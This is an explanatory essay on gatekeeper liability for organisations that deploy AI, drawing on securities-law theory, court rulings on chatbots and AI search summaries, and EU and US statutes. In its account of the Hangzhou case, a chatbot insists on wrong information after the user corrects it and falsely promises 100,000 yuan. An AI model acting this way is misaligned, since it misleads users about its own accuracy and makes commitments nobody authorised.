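# Making deployers legally responsible gatekeepers for AI outputs

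## What gatekeepers, deployers and liability rules are

Gatekeeper liability makes a private party legally responsible for harm it failed to stop, even though someone else was the main wrongdoer. It is established in business law, where investors deceived by a company may be able to recover money from the accountants or banks that helped with the deal, as well as from the company. Legislators and courts now have to decide whether organisations that use artificial intelligence should be similarly liable for the outputs they pass on. A hospital could then be liable for a message to a patient, a bank for a refusal of credit, and a law firm for a brief.

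In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. A gatekeeper stalls a transaction by refusing a signature, a service or an approval, and need not investigate crimes or punish anyone. Kraakman described such parties as "de facto cops on the beat". In most settings, their liability supplements the direct pursuit of the wrongdoer.

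Some writers on financial markets use "gatekeeper" more narrowly. *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2005) contrasts the broad notion with that of the law professor John Coffee, who uses the word for a reputational intermediary, a firm that verifies what a client tells the market and backs it with its own reputation. The broad sense suits AI better, because a clinic that forwards a computer-drafted message can decline to send it but does not certify it to anyone.

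Most of the experience with these duties comes from the sale of company shares and bonds, where auditors, underwriters and attorneys stand between a company and its investors. An auditor examines a company's financial statements and certifies that they fairly present its position. The company pays for the audit, and investors rely on the certificate. Public companies in the United States must file audited accounts. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) recounts that the Supreme Court has described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes the public complete independence from the client.

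A securities underwriter is an investment bank that brings a new issue of shares or bonds to market. By taking on the offering, it in effect approves the company's account of itself, and buyers rely on it to have checked that account. The issuing company pays the bank, in many offerings only if some or all of the securities sell, so the bank has a reason to want the sale to go through. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the underwriter if the registration statement, the disclosure document for the offering, is misleading. Under what lawyers call the due diligence defence, the bank is not liable if it proves that it made its own reasonable investigation instead of taking management's word.

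A corporate attorney's approval is less visible. Besides giving advice, a lawyer in many transactions writes a legal opinion, a judgement on how a court would resolve a specific point, and the deal may not go forward without it. The client pays for the opinion, but the other party often relies on it. A lawyer who has reason to expect this owes that party reasonable care. In nearly all other work, the lawyer's loyalty is to the client, so Laby classes attorneys as "dependent" gatekeepers and auditors as independent ones.

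### A clinic and its message assistant

A clinic might buy a software assistant that drafts replies to messages patients send through its website, using each message and parts of the patient's record. The assistant's vendor pays a large AI company for access to a language model, adds instructions, connects the patient records and sells the package under its own brand. A nurse reviews each draft, corrects or replaces it if needed, and sends the result. One day a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, a combination that can cause serious bleeding, and the assistant drafts a friendly reply saying she can.

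This example involves five parties. The company that trained the model and the firm that built the assistant on top of it are both developers, a term that covers anyone who builds an AI model or an AI system. Where the difference matters, the terms "model developer" and "product firm" distinguish them. The clinic is the deployer, meaning the business, professional or public body that uses an AI system in its own activity and passes its outputs on or acts on them. The nurse is the reviewer, the employee who in practice exercises the clinic's power to withhold outputs. The patient is the recipient, who had no part in producing the reply and cannot easily check it.

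Sources use different terms for the same companies, and a reader who misses the difference can easily assign a duty to the wrong one. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), defines a "provider" as any body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It defines a "deployer" as a body "using an AI system under its authority", excluding private, non-professional use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, instead reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and they call the clinic a "user".

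Reed and colleagues' observation about who knows what applies under either set of names. Developers know their model's limitations and typical failures but not how each customer will use it. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the setting in which harm occurs. The organisation at the end understands its own use best but may not know about weaknesses that companies further up have already found. In the example, the clinic knows that this patient takes a blood thinner but may not know that the model is unreliable on drug interactions.

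Real hospitals work in much this way. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital for sixteen weeks in 2024. OpenAI's models, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, drafted replies inside Epic's patient-record software. Clinicians had to review a draft before sending it, and they chose to start from the draft in 58 percent of 919 replies. A team of medical and technical experts wrote the model's instructions with feedback from the hospital's own AI team, so the deployer helped shape the product. The clinicians who reviewed the drafts could not see those instructions, and an agreement with Epic kept the hospital from publishing them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes other live pilots with a similar set-up, in which clinicians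 had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7 percent of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates, but the simulation does show the kind of mistake the nurse is there to stop.

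The chain can be shorter than the clinic's. A company that builds a chatbot and runs it on its own website is both developer and deployer, and the clearest example is an AI company that offers the public a chatbot on its own model. Usually no employee reads the answers before the customer does, so the company has to withhold them in other ways, such as using automatic filters, limiting the topics the chatbot covers, or not offering the service. Many AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, including payments, also act before a person checks what they are doing. The deployer's real opportunity to refuse an action is therefore when it decides what the agent is allowed to do.

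So the clinic fits Kraakman's definition because it can refuse to send the reply, but it is an unusual gatekeeper. An auditor checks a client who may be lying and who pays for the audit, whereas the clinic checks for faults in a product that it pays for itself. There may be no wrongdoer in the ordinary sense, since nobody intended the advice about ibuprofen. The clinic also sends the reply as its own. It is tempted to approve replies too easily mostly because it wants to save its nurses' time, not because an outside client is pressing it. Lessons from auditors therefore need some adapting before they apply to deployers.

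### Who pays, and what the threat of paying does

Suppose that checking the clinic's drug questions costs 100 dollars of a pharmacist's time per message and prevents a 5 percent chance of a harm worth 10,000 dollars. The expected harm without the check is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 dollars, so the check is worthwhile for the clinic and its patients taken together. But if the patient bears the loss, the clinic saves 100 dollars by skipping the check.

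Under strict liability, the clinic pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Skipping the check now costs it 500 dollars on average, so it has a reason to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a rule of this kind to producers for defects in software and AI systems. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law.

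Negligence means that the clinic pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand offered a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

In the clinic's case 100 is less than 500, so a clinic that skipped the check would lose in court, and a clinic that foresees this will check. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and American judges do not give juries the formula, but it captures the logic. Under either rule, the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand, an effect called deterrence.

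When the check is cheap, both rules lead to the same conduct. If it costs 600 dollars, the clinic will skip it under either rule, because the expected harm is only 500 dollars. Under negligence the clinic then owes nothing, because it behaved reasonably, and patients bear the expected loss. Under strict liability the clinic bears it. The choice of rule therefore affects how much the clinic uses the assistant. If each AI-drafted answer to a drug question is worth 300 dollars to the clinic, under negligence it can keep gaining that amount while patients lose an expected 500 dollars per answer. Under strict liability it would lose 200 dollars per answer and would stop using the assistant for such questions. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) makes the general point that a negligence rule does not bring the scale of a firm's activity into line with its costs, because the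 firm does not bear all of them.

Vicarious liability, which already applies to employers, combines strict liability and negligence. If the nurse carelessly sends the wrong reply, the clinic generally has to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. The clinic's liability is strict, but in most cases it depends on an employee's negligence. If the nurse was careful and no reasonable reviewer would have caught the error, the injured patient gets no compensation under this rule.

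These figures hold only if the clinic pays in full whenever it owes. A clinic with only 1,500 dollars in assets has an expected loss of 5 percent of 1,500, or 75 dollars, so it will skip the 100-dollar check. Lawyers call a party that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof. A rich clinic may also skip the check if only one injured patient in ten sues, because its expected bill is then 50 dollars.

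The calculation also depends on the check always working. If the pharmacist catches only one dangerous reply in five, the check prevents 100 dollars of expected harm, which just covers its cost. Checking also takes longer for some messages than for others. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a fair part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before they began their reply, against 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page, and they saved no significant time overall. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a later study, which found that messages interpreting clinical information took physicians the longest per message, while scheduling messages took the most time in total because physicians edited them so often.

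Other parties besides the clinic could also prevent the harm. Suppose the product firm could screen every draft against a database of drug interactions for 5 dollars a message, and the patient could get a second opinion for 150 dollars. The product firm is then the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply, and the economic argument for a duty on the clinic weakens. The idea comes mainly from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It is hard to apply because outsiders seldom have the figures and the answer depends on the error. The product firm can screen for known interactions, but perhaps only the clinic knows that the patient stopped taking a pill last week.

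Even a well-placed gatekeeper can fail, and it does so in one of three ways:

- It does not see the error, because a fluent draft conceals it or because the gatekeeper would rather not look, which the law professor Andrew Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls a "head-in-the-sand" approach.
- It sees the error and lets it through, often to keep a client or save time, and in the model of Ganuza and Gómez it can afterwards pretend to have seen nothing.
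- Stopping errors costs more than it saves, as when a clinic holds back so many harmless replies that patients wait days for an answer, a version of the trade-off between better incentives and damage to markets that Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, analyses.

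## What courts and legislatures already require of deployers

Deployers already have duties from three sources, and any new duty has to fit around them. Courts have begun to treat chatbot answers and AI summaries as the company's own words, so the ordinary rules on misleading or defamatory statements apply. Legislatures, notably in the European Union, Colorado and California, have written rules for organisations that use AI. Doctors, lawyers and financial firms also have professional duties that predate AI and still apply when software does part of the work. Some of these duties require a correct result, some require reasonable care and some require only a list of steps, a difference that matters a good deal to anyone harmed by an output.

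### Outputs as the company's own words

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused, although an employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

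In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia treated a chatbot's incorrect information as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website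 against another.

The formal standard, then, was reasonable care. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken any and did not describe how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal inferred carelessness from the chatbot's wrong answer in a few sentences. The decision gives little guidance to a company that tested its chatbot and can prove it. It also leaves open whether a deployer can use its contract terms to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's answers, because Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them.

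The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Few customers would spend months on emails and a tribunal claim for that amount, so the prospect of paying it is a weak deterrent, just as a rich clinic can ignore errors that hardly anyone sues over.

A German consumer association sued Aesthetify GmbH, an aesthetic-medicine company, because the chatbot on its website gave patients incorrect specialist titles for its doctors. This remedy does not depend on individual customers. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm had no doubt that the replies were the company's own commercial acts, which made the false titles unfair competition. The court also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026)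 treats this case and Moffatt's as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static web pages.

The judgment, dated 12 May 2026 and published by the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, forbids the company to repeat the statements, with detention of its managing directors as the ultimate sanction. The company must also pay the association 260 euros plus interest, and the costs of the case. The injunction does not depend on fault, so the company must actually prevent the statements, and careful testing would not have been a defence. A patient who chose the practice because of a false title gets nothing from the association's suit. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the ruling was not final as of June 2026, since the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

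#### Munich and the AI Overviews

The fullest reasoning so far comes from a case about Google, which both builds and operates its system and is therefore a less typical deployer than Aesthetify. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google's search box in January 2026, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a generated text above the ordinary search results, then described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and associated it with subscription traps run by other firms. It also advised victims on what to do. One of the pages it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

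The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

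On 28 May 2026 the Munich I regional court granted an interim injunction against Google. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), rests on the distinction between direct and indirect disturbers. A direct disturber causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect disturber knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong and had the legal power to prevent it, which is very close to a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated search engines as indirect disturbers for ordinary search results. It reasoned that a search engine could not vet the whole internet, and so had to act only after specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first sight.

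Google wanted its AI overviews to get the same treatment as search engines. The Munich court refused and held Google liable as a direct disturber, because the overview answered the question in its own words, with its own structure and recommendations, and above all made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the overviews. The court also thought that the reasons for sparing search engines did not apply, since Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anybody, and people can navigate the internet without AI summaries. Google asserted at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

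Google's other main defence was that users can check for themselves, because they see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could compare the overview with its sources but still rejected the defence. It reasoned that the overview went beyond its sources, so it was not simply passing on what they said. A speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research might expose it, and German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper. The court also found that the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. Finally, if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

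The third reason leaves deployers a narrow possible defense, since a prominent warning inside the answer would have changed the facts. But the last reason suggests the result would have been the same.

The judgment's fallback position may matter more to someone drafting a duty. The court was prepared to consider that the obligation to check begins only with a complaint. Google had received a complaint twice and had not compared the text with its sources. But the court would not limit the obligation to obvious violations. People wrongly described by an overview cannot sue the websites it draws on, because those websites never made the claim, so a duty confined to obvious cases would leave many of them with no one to sue. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the ruling could matter more to operators than the question of whose statement the overview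 was.

Google must now keep the listed claims about the publisher out of its overviews or face fines of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The order was still necessary after the text changed, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) adds the technical reason that such a system can generate similar content again at any time. The order does not depend on fault, but it also provides no compensation. Under German law on business reputation, it protects the company that the overview described, but not a reader who acted on a wrong answer. Tech Times's *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

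Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the falsehood was ordinary but the liability theory was unusual. The theory treats the operator as the author of the harm, so the law does not need to treat it as a gatekeeper. This is convenient for a drafter, who does not have to address what a gatekeeper should have noticed, but it works only where the public sees the output as the company's own.

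#### Rulings that went the other way

Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different conclusion about the same product. The claimant belonged to a perfume group, and Google's AI texts had pointed users to cheaper "scent twins" of its brands, with links to the sellers. The claimant sought an injunction under trademark and unfair-competition law, but LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application and ordered the claimant to pay the costs. The court held that a reasonably attentive user understands such a text as a search format built on other people's websites and knows that Google does not sell perfume.

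Commentators disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. Grünecker thinks the courts hold markedly different views of what a search engine is. It prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the operator's statement would encourage excessive blocking. SKW Schwarz thinks both courts asked whether the output still looks like a search result or has become an independent statement. SKW Schwarz's reading fits the facts better. In the Berlin case, each statement linked to a matching search result, whereas the Munich overview had invented a connection between companies. The two claims also had different legal requirements, since trademark law applies only if Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. Neither ruling settles what happens when a summary accurately reflects false sources.

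The Hangzhou Internet Court went further in the deployer's favour in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When Liang tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted it was right, said the user would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains why the claim failed.

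The promise did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used it to express an intention to pay. Given how such systems work, Liang could not reasonably rely on the offer either. On the wrong information, the court chose fault over strict product liability. It regarded generative AI as a service, with no stable quality that anyone could inspect, and thought strict liability would burden innovation too heavily. It then divided the duty of care into three parts:

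- For illegal or harmful content, the operator has stricter duties of review. For mere inaccuracy it has to take effective measures, and need not guarantee that answers are true.
- The operator must tell users prominently that answers come from an AI and may be wrong, with specific warnings where health, safety or property is at stake.
- The operator must use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry, and better ones in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

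The company had done all of this, so it was not at fault. Liang had also suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

The court's reasoning depends heavily on the kind of chatbot. Someone who runs a general assistant cannot check its answers on every subject in advance, but an airline knows its own refund policy, and a medical practice knows its doctors' qualifications. Most deployers are like the airline and the practice, since they use a chatbot to talk about their own products. The clinic in our example has part of what it needs to check the chatbot's answers in the patient's record. Even under the Hangzhou test, it would face the heightened duty for healthcare.

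In May 2025, in Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia state court also ruled for a chatbot's operator. It granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in a defamation suit over false statements that ChatGPT had generated about a radio host, relying partly on OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT could be wrong. A newer suit, which the activist Robby Starbuck brought against Google in Delaware over allegedly defamatory AI statements, is still at an early stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google lost its bid to have the case thrown out, which means only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The opinion published by Delaware Courts mentions two letters that Starbuck sent to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025, although the judge did not know which statements they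 identified. Such letters can matter a great deal because an American public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified the musician as a sex offender.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it does human staff, because otherwise companies would have a reason to replace employees with software to escape responsibility for mistakes. The Hangzhou court took the opposite view, that the chatbot was neither agent nor messenger. Schneier's argument is strong when a company replaces an employee with a machine, but weaker for a general chatbot that never replaced anyone who could have legally bound the company.

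### Duties written into statute

The Munich court found that the EU's AI Act gave the publisher only a right to complain to a regulator, in addition to its remedies under national law. The Act's rules for deployers have the same limit. Most are in Article 26, which gives a person harmed by a wrong output no claim for damages when a deployer breaks those rules.

Article 26 covers only "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applicants, scoring individuals' creditworthiness or triaging emergency patients, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system must use it according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently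 representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor how the system performs, a duty that banks satisfy by following the governance rules of EU financial law. If the bank has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such a system to help decide about them.

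Article 26 of the EU AI Act lists steps that deployers of high-risk AI systems must take, though words such as "competence" require some judgement. A deployer can take every step and still pass on a wrong output, because the article does not set a share of errors that human overseers must catch. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. An affected person can complain to them and, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, can also demand an explanation of a decision with serious effects. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

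As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied Article 26 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the change came so close to the original deadline, drafters should take the final dates from the Official Journal.

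The clinic's message assistant probably falls outside Article 26. Drafting replies to patients is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the software would count as high-risk only if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Other rules still apply. MME (2026), a law firm, notes that since 2 August 2026 the Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are communicating with an AI. MME adds that under EU data-protection law a chatbot's operator may be responsible for the accuracy of personal data in its answers.

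Colorado's 2024 statute, SB 24-205, required deployers of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that ran a risk-management programme and assessed the impact of its systems every year was presumed to have taken such care. Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the statute with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which sets out a list of steps instead of a standard of care and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

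The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and healthcare. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role and give the person a way to correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. Someone refused a flat because of a mistaken record may get the decision reversed, but cannot get money under this law for the weeks without a home. The law does not cover wrong outputs that don't lead to one of the listed decisions, which probably excludes the clinic's advice about ibuprofen. New York City's law on audits of hiring software also prescribes steps for deployers to follow.

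California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rivers rejected essentially the same defence from Air Canada without relying on a statute. AB 316 creates no new duty or claim, so the injured person still has to prove negligence, or whatever else the claim requires, and that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

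The defendant keeps its other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A clinic sued in California over the ibuprofen reply could not argue that the assistant acted on its own, but it could argue that its nurse had reviewed the draft with reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen such an error from a system that had answered similar questions correctly for a year. The second argument is close to the one the statute forbids, and courts will have to distinguish the two.

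Another California statute, AB 3030, applies directly to the clinic. Since January 2025, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to include a notice that AI produced the message and instructions for reaching a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives the clinic a reason to have a nurse review each draft, but the exemption does not depend on how thorough the review is. Licensing authorities enforce the requirement, and the statute leaves compensation for wrong answers to malpractice law.

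### Professional duties that AI leaves unchanged

Malpractice law requires reasonable care. A doctor or hospital is liable if the treatment or advice fell below what a reasonably competent practitioner would have given and the failure injured the patient, even if the wrong advice began as a computer's draft. The patient can sue for damages, and a licensing board can discipline the professional separately. Injuries from errors that a careful reviewer would miss still go uncompensated, and that gap grows as errors in the drafts become harder to spot.

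German practices have to consider both this duty and the one from Hamm. ZWP online's *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?*, an article for dental and medical practices, applies the Hamm ruling to website chatbots, automatic appointment confirmations, text modules for informing patients and diagnostic aids. The last two call for some caution, because Hamm concerned misleading advertising, where a false statement is enough for an injunction. A patient who wants compensation because a practice gave them wrong information before an operation will still have to rely on medical liability law.

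A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the general duties of competence and supervision to generative AI, and the amount of checking it expects depends on the tool and the task. The formal standard is again reasonable care rather than a correct result, but the difference nearly disappears for invented cases, because any lawyer who looks one up will discover that it does not exist. Judges can punish the lawyer directly, without waiting for an injured client to sue. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that one judge barred a Californian attorney from a Massachusetts case and ordered payment of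 up to 10,000 dollars in costs. Rule 11 does not cover contracts and advice that never come before a court, so there the client has to discover the mistake and bring a malpractice claim.

Financial firms must achieve specific results in some areas and maintain reasonable processes in others. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, even if its model cannot supply any. This limits which models a lender can use. Applicants can sue and regulators can take action, but if the lender reports its reasons accurately and does not discriminate, the Act offers no remedy for a refusal that merely resulted from a bad prediction. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires firms to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and in 2024 it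 reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. If a chatbot promises a customer unrealistic returns, FINRA can therefore fine the firm, but a customer who lost money has to bring a separate claim, usually in arbitration.

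## Deciding whether the deployer is the right party for the duty

A legislator who wants to add a duty for deployers needs to ask whether someone else could prevent the harm more easily. Courts have little need to ask this when they treat an output as the company's own statement. If a deployer cannot see the errors, or already has every reason to stop them, the duty costs money and prevents very little. Kraakman's 1986 article is still the usual place to start because it sets out when the law should enlist a private party.

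### Four tests for a gatekeeper

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the criteria that Kraakman proposed:

- Deterrence: there is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter".
- Incentives: the gatekeeper's private reasons to step in are missing or inadequate.
- Prevention: the gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other options the market gives them.
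- Detection: legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to find the misconduct at reasonable cost.

The deterrence test is whether penalties can deter the main wrongdoer. *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) lists the usual reasons they fail: nobody can identify or find the wrongdoer, the wrongdoer cannot weigh their own interests, or the wrongdoer has too little money to fear a judgment. Penalties work better on an established organisation, which has a reputation to lose, employees who may report it and enough money to be worth suing.

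Under the incentive test, strong private incentives count against liability, because the law would be ordering people to do what they already do. For example, an audit firm with many clients has its own reason to refuse a fraudulent one. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that the firm's reputation with all its clients should be worth more than it could gain by misrepresenting one. This incentive is weaker when one client provides much of the firm's income, or when investors cannot tell afterwards that the audit was bad.

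Under the prevention test, a gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent wrongdoing, and its refusal must make a difference. Kraakman later wrote that, for deliberate wrongdoing, success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". The detection test concerns the cost of detecting wrongdoing, and Kraakman also counted the friction that checking creates for innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

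All this assumes a wrongdoer, which the clinic's case lacks, so "misconduct" has to mean a harmful output when applied to AI. The software has no money to pay a fine and can't be deterred by one. The companies involved are mostly the kind of established organisation that Hu expects penalties to deter. The deterrence test therefore depends on whether ordinary lawsuits and fines against whichever company is liable for the output already provide enough deterrence.

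### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman also distinguished two kinds of gatekeeper, bouncers and chaperones. A bouncer turns people away based on something simple and visible, as a shop assistant does when refusing to sell alcohol to a minor. A chaperone, such as a company's regular lawyer, has a long relationship with the client and watches and influences what the client does. Zittrain lists a further role, the whistleblower, who reports wrongdoing to the authorities.

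A deployer acts as a bouncer when it decides whether to buy a tool and which questions the tool may answer. It acts as a chaperone when it regularly reviews and corrects outputs and adjusts the instructions. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to do both, through its duties to monitor, suspend and report. Chaperoning costs much more because it needs competent staff for as long as the tool runs, while a bouncer can set a rule once.

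American cases on online defamation show how a badly drawn duty can discourage companies from screening content. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 a court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookseller, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was carrying defamatory material. CompuServe won. In 1995 another court compared its competitor Prodigy to a newspaper publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards for objectionable material, and so held it more responsible for what users wrote. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the decision the next year.

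A duty that fell only on deployers who review their outputs would create the same incentive. The clinic could avoid the duty by letting its assistant answer patients without a nurse's review. The exemption for reviewed messages in California's AB 3030 creates the opposite incentive.

### Four deployers against the tests

Suppose a hospital uses software to mark suspicious areas on chest X-rays, and a radiologist also reads every image. If both miss a tumour, the patient finds out months later and can't tell whether the software, the scanner or the radiologist was at fault, so ordinary lawsuits deter only in part. Kraakman mentions this difficulty as a general reason to hold the firm liable, since an outsider may be unable to work out which of many agents caused an injury, while the firm can investigate, retrain or screen. The hospital's own incentives are mixed, because it wants accurate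 diagnoses but may well have bought the software to read more images per hour. It can stop an output, since the radiologist has the last word. Detecting errors looks affordable, because the hospital employs specialists and can compare the software's marks with later diagnoses, though experiments would have to measure how often radiologists overrule a wrong mark.

An airline's chatbot mostly makes mistakes about the airline's own rules. The airline is easy to find and legally responsible for what the chatbot says, so ordinary penalties work against it. Those penalties are small, as the 812 dollars in Moffatt showed, but larger direct remedies, such as the Aesthetify injunction, can fix that. The airline has more reason to prevent some mistakes than others. A chatbot that promises too much costs it money once customers can hold the airline to the promise, but one that wrongly denies a refund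 saves it money, and the customer may never learn of the mistake. The airline can easily prevent and detect both kinds of mistake because it wrote the rules and can restrict the chatbot to them.

An employer might use software that ranks job applicants and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. Discrimination law applies to the employer directly, but an applicant sees only a rejection and rarely has grounds to sue. The employer also has little private incentive to catch the software's mistakes. It notices a bad hire, but it never meets the good candidates the software rejected, and losing them matters little to it as long as enough good ones remain. Yet it could easily prevent the harm, because it can interview whomever it likes.

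Detecting faults is harder. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that AI systems often produce too many outcomes for people to evaluate each one, so overseers have to work from samples and can usefully catch only faults that recur systematically. If one rejection in 1,000 is plainly wrong, a random sample of 100 rejections will contain no such case about nine times in ten. Systematic differences between groups are much easier to find, because the employer can compare pass rates. The law would have to specify which comparison counts, because researchers have not settled what "fairness" means in AI, as Langenbucher notes.

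The last deployer is a gift shop with two staff, whose owner uses a general-purpose assistant to answer emails. A customer asks whether the lily of the valley on sale is safe in a house with a toddler, and the assistant drafts a reply saying that it is harmless, though the plant is poisonous. Ordinary penalties deter the shop poorly because it has little money, and a new liability would deter it poorly for the same reason. The owner already has a strong incentive to avoid poisoning a regular customer's child, and lacks only the knowledge that the plant is dangerous. Checking every answer means looking it up, which is the work the owner bought the assistant to avoid. If the shop declines to answer, the customer can ask the same assistant at home and may get the same wrong answer.

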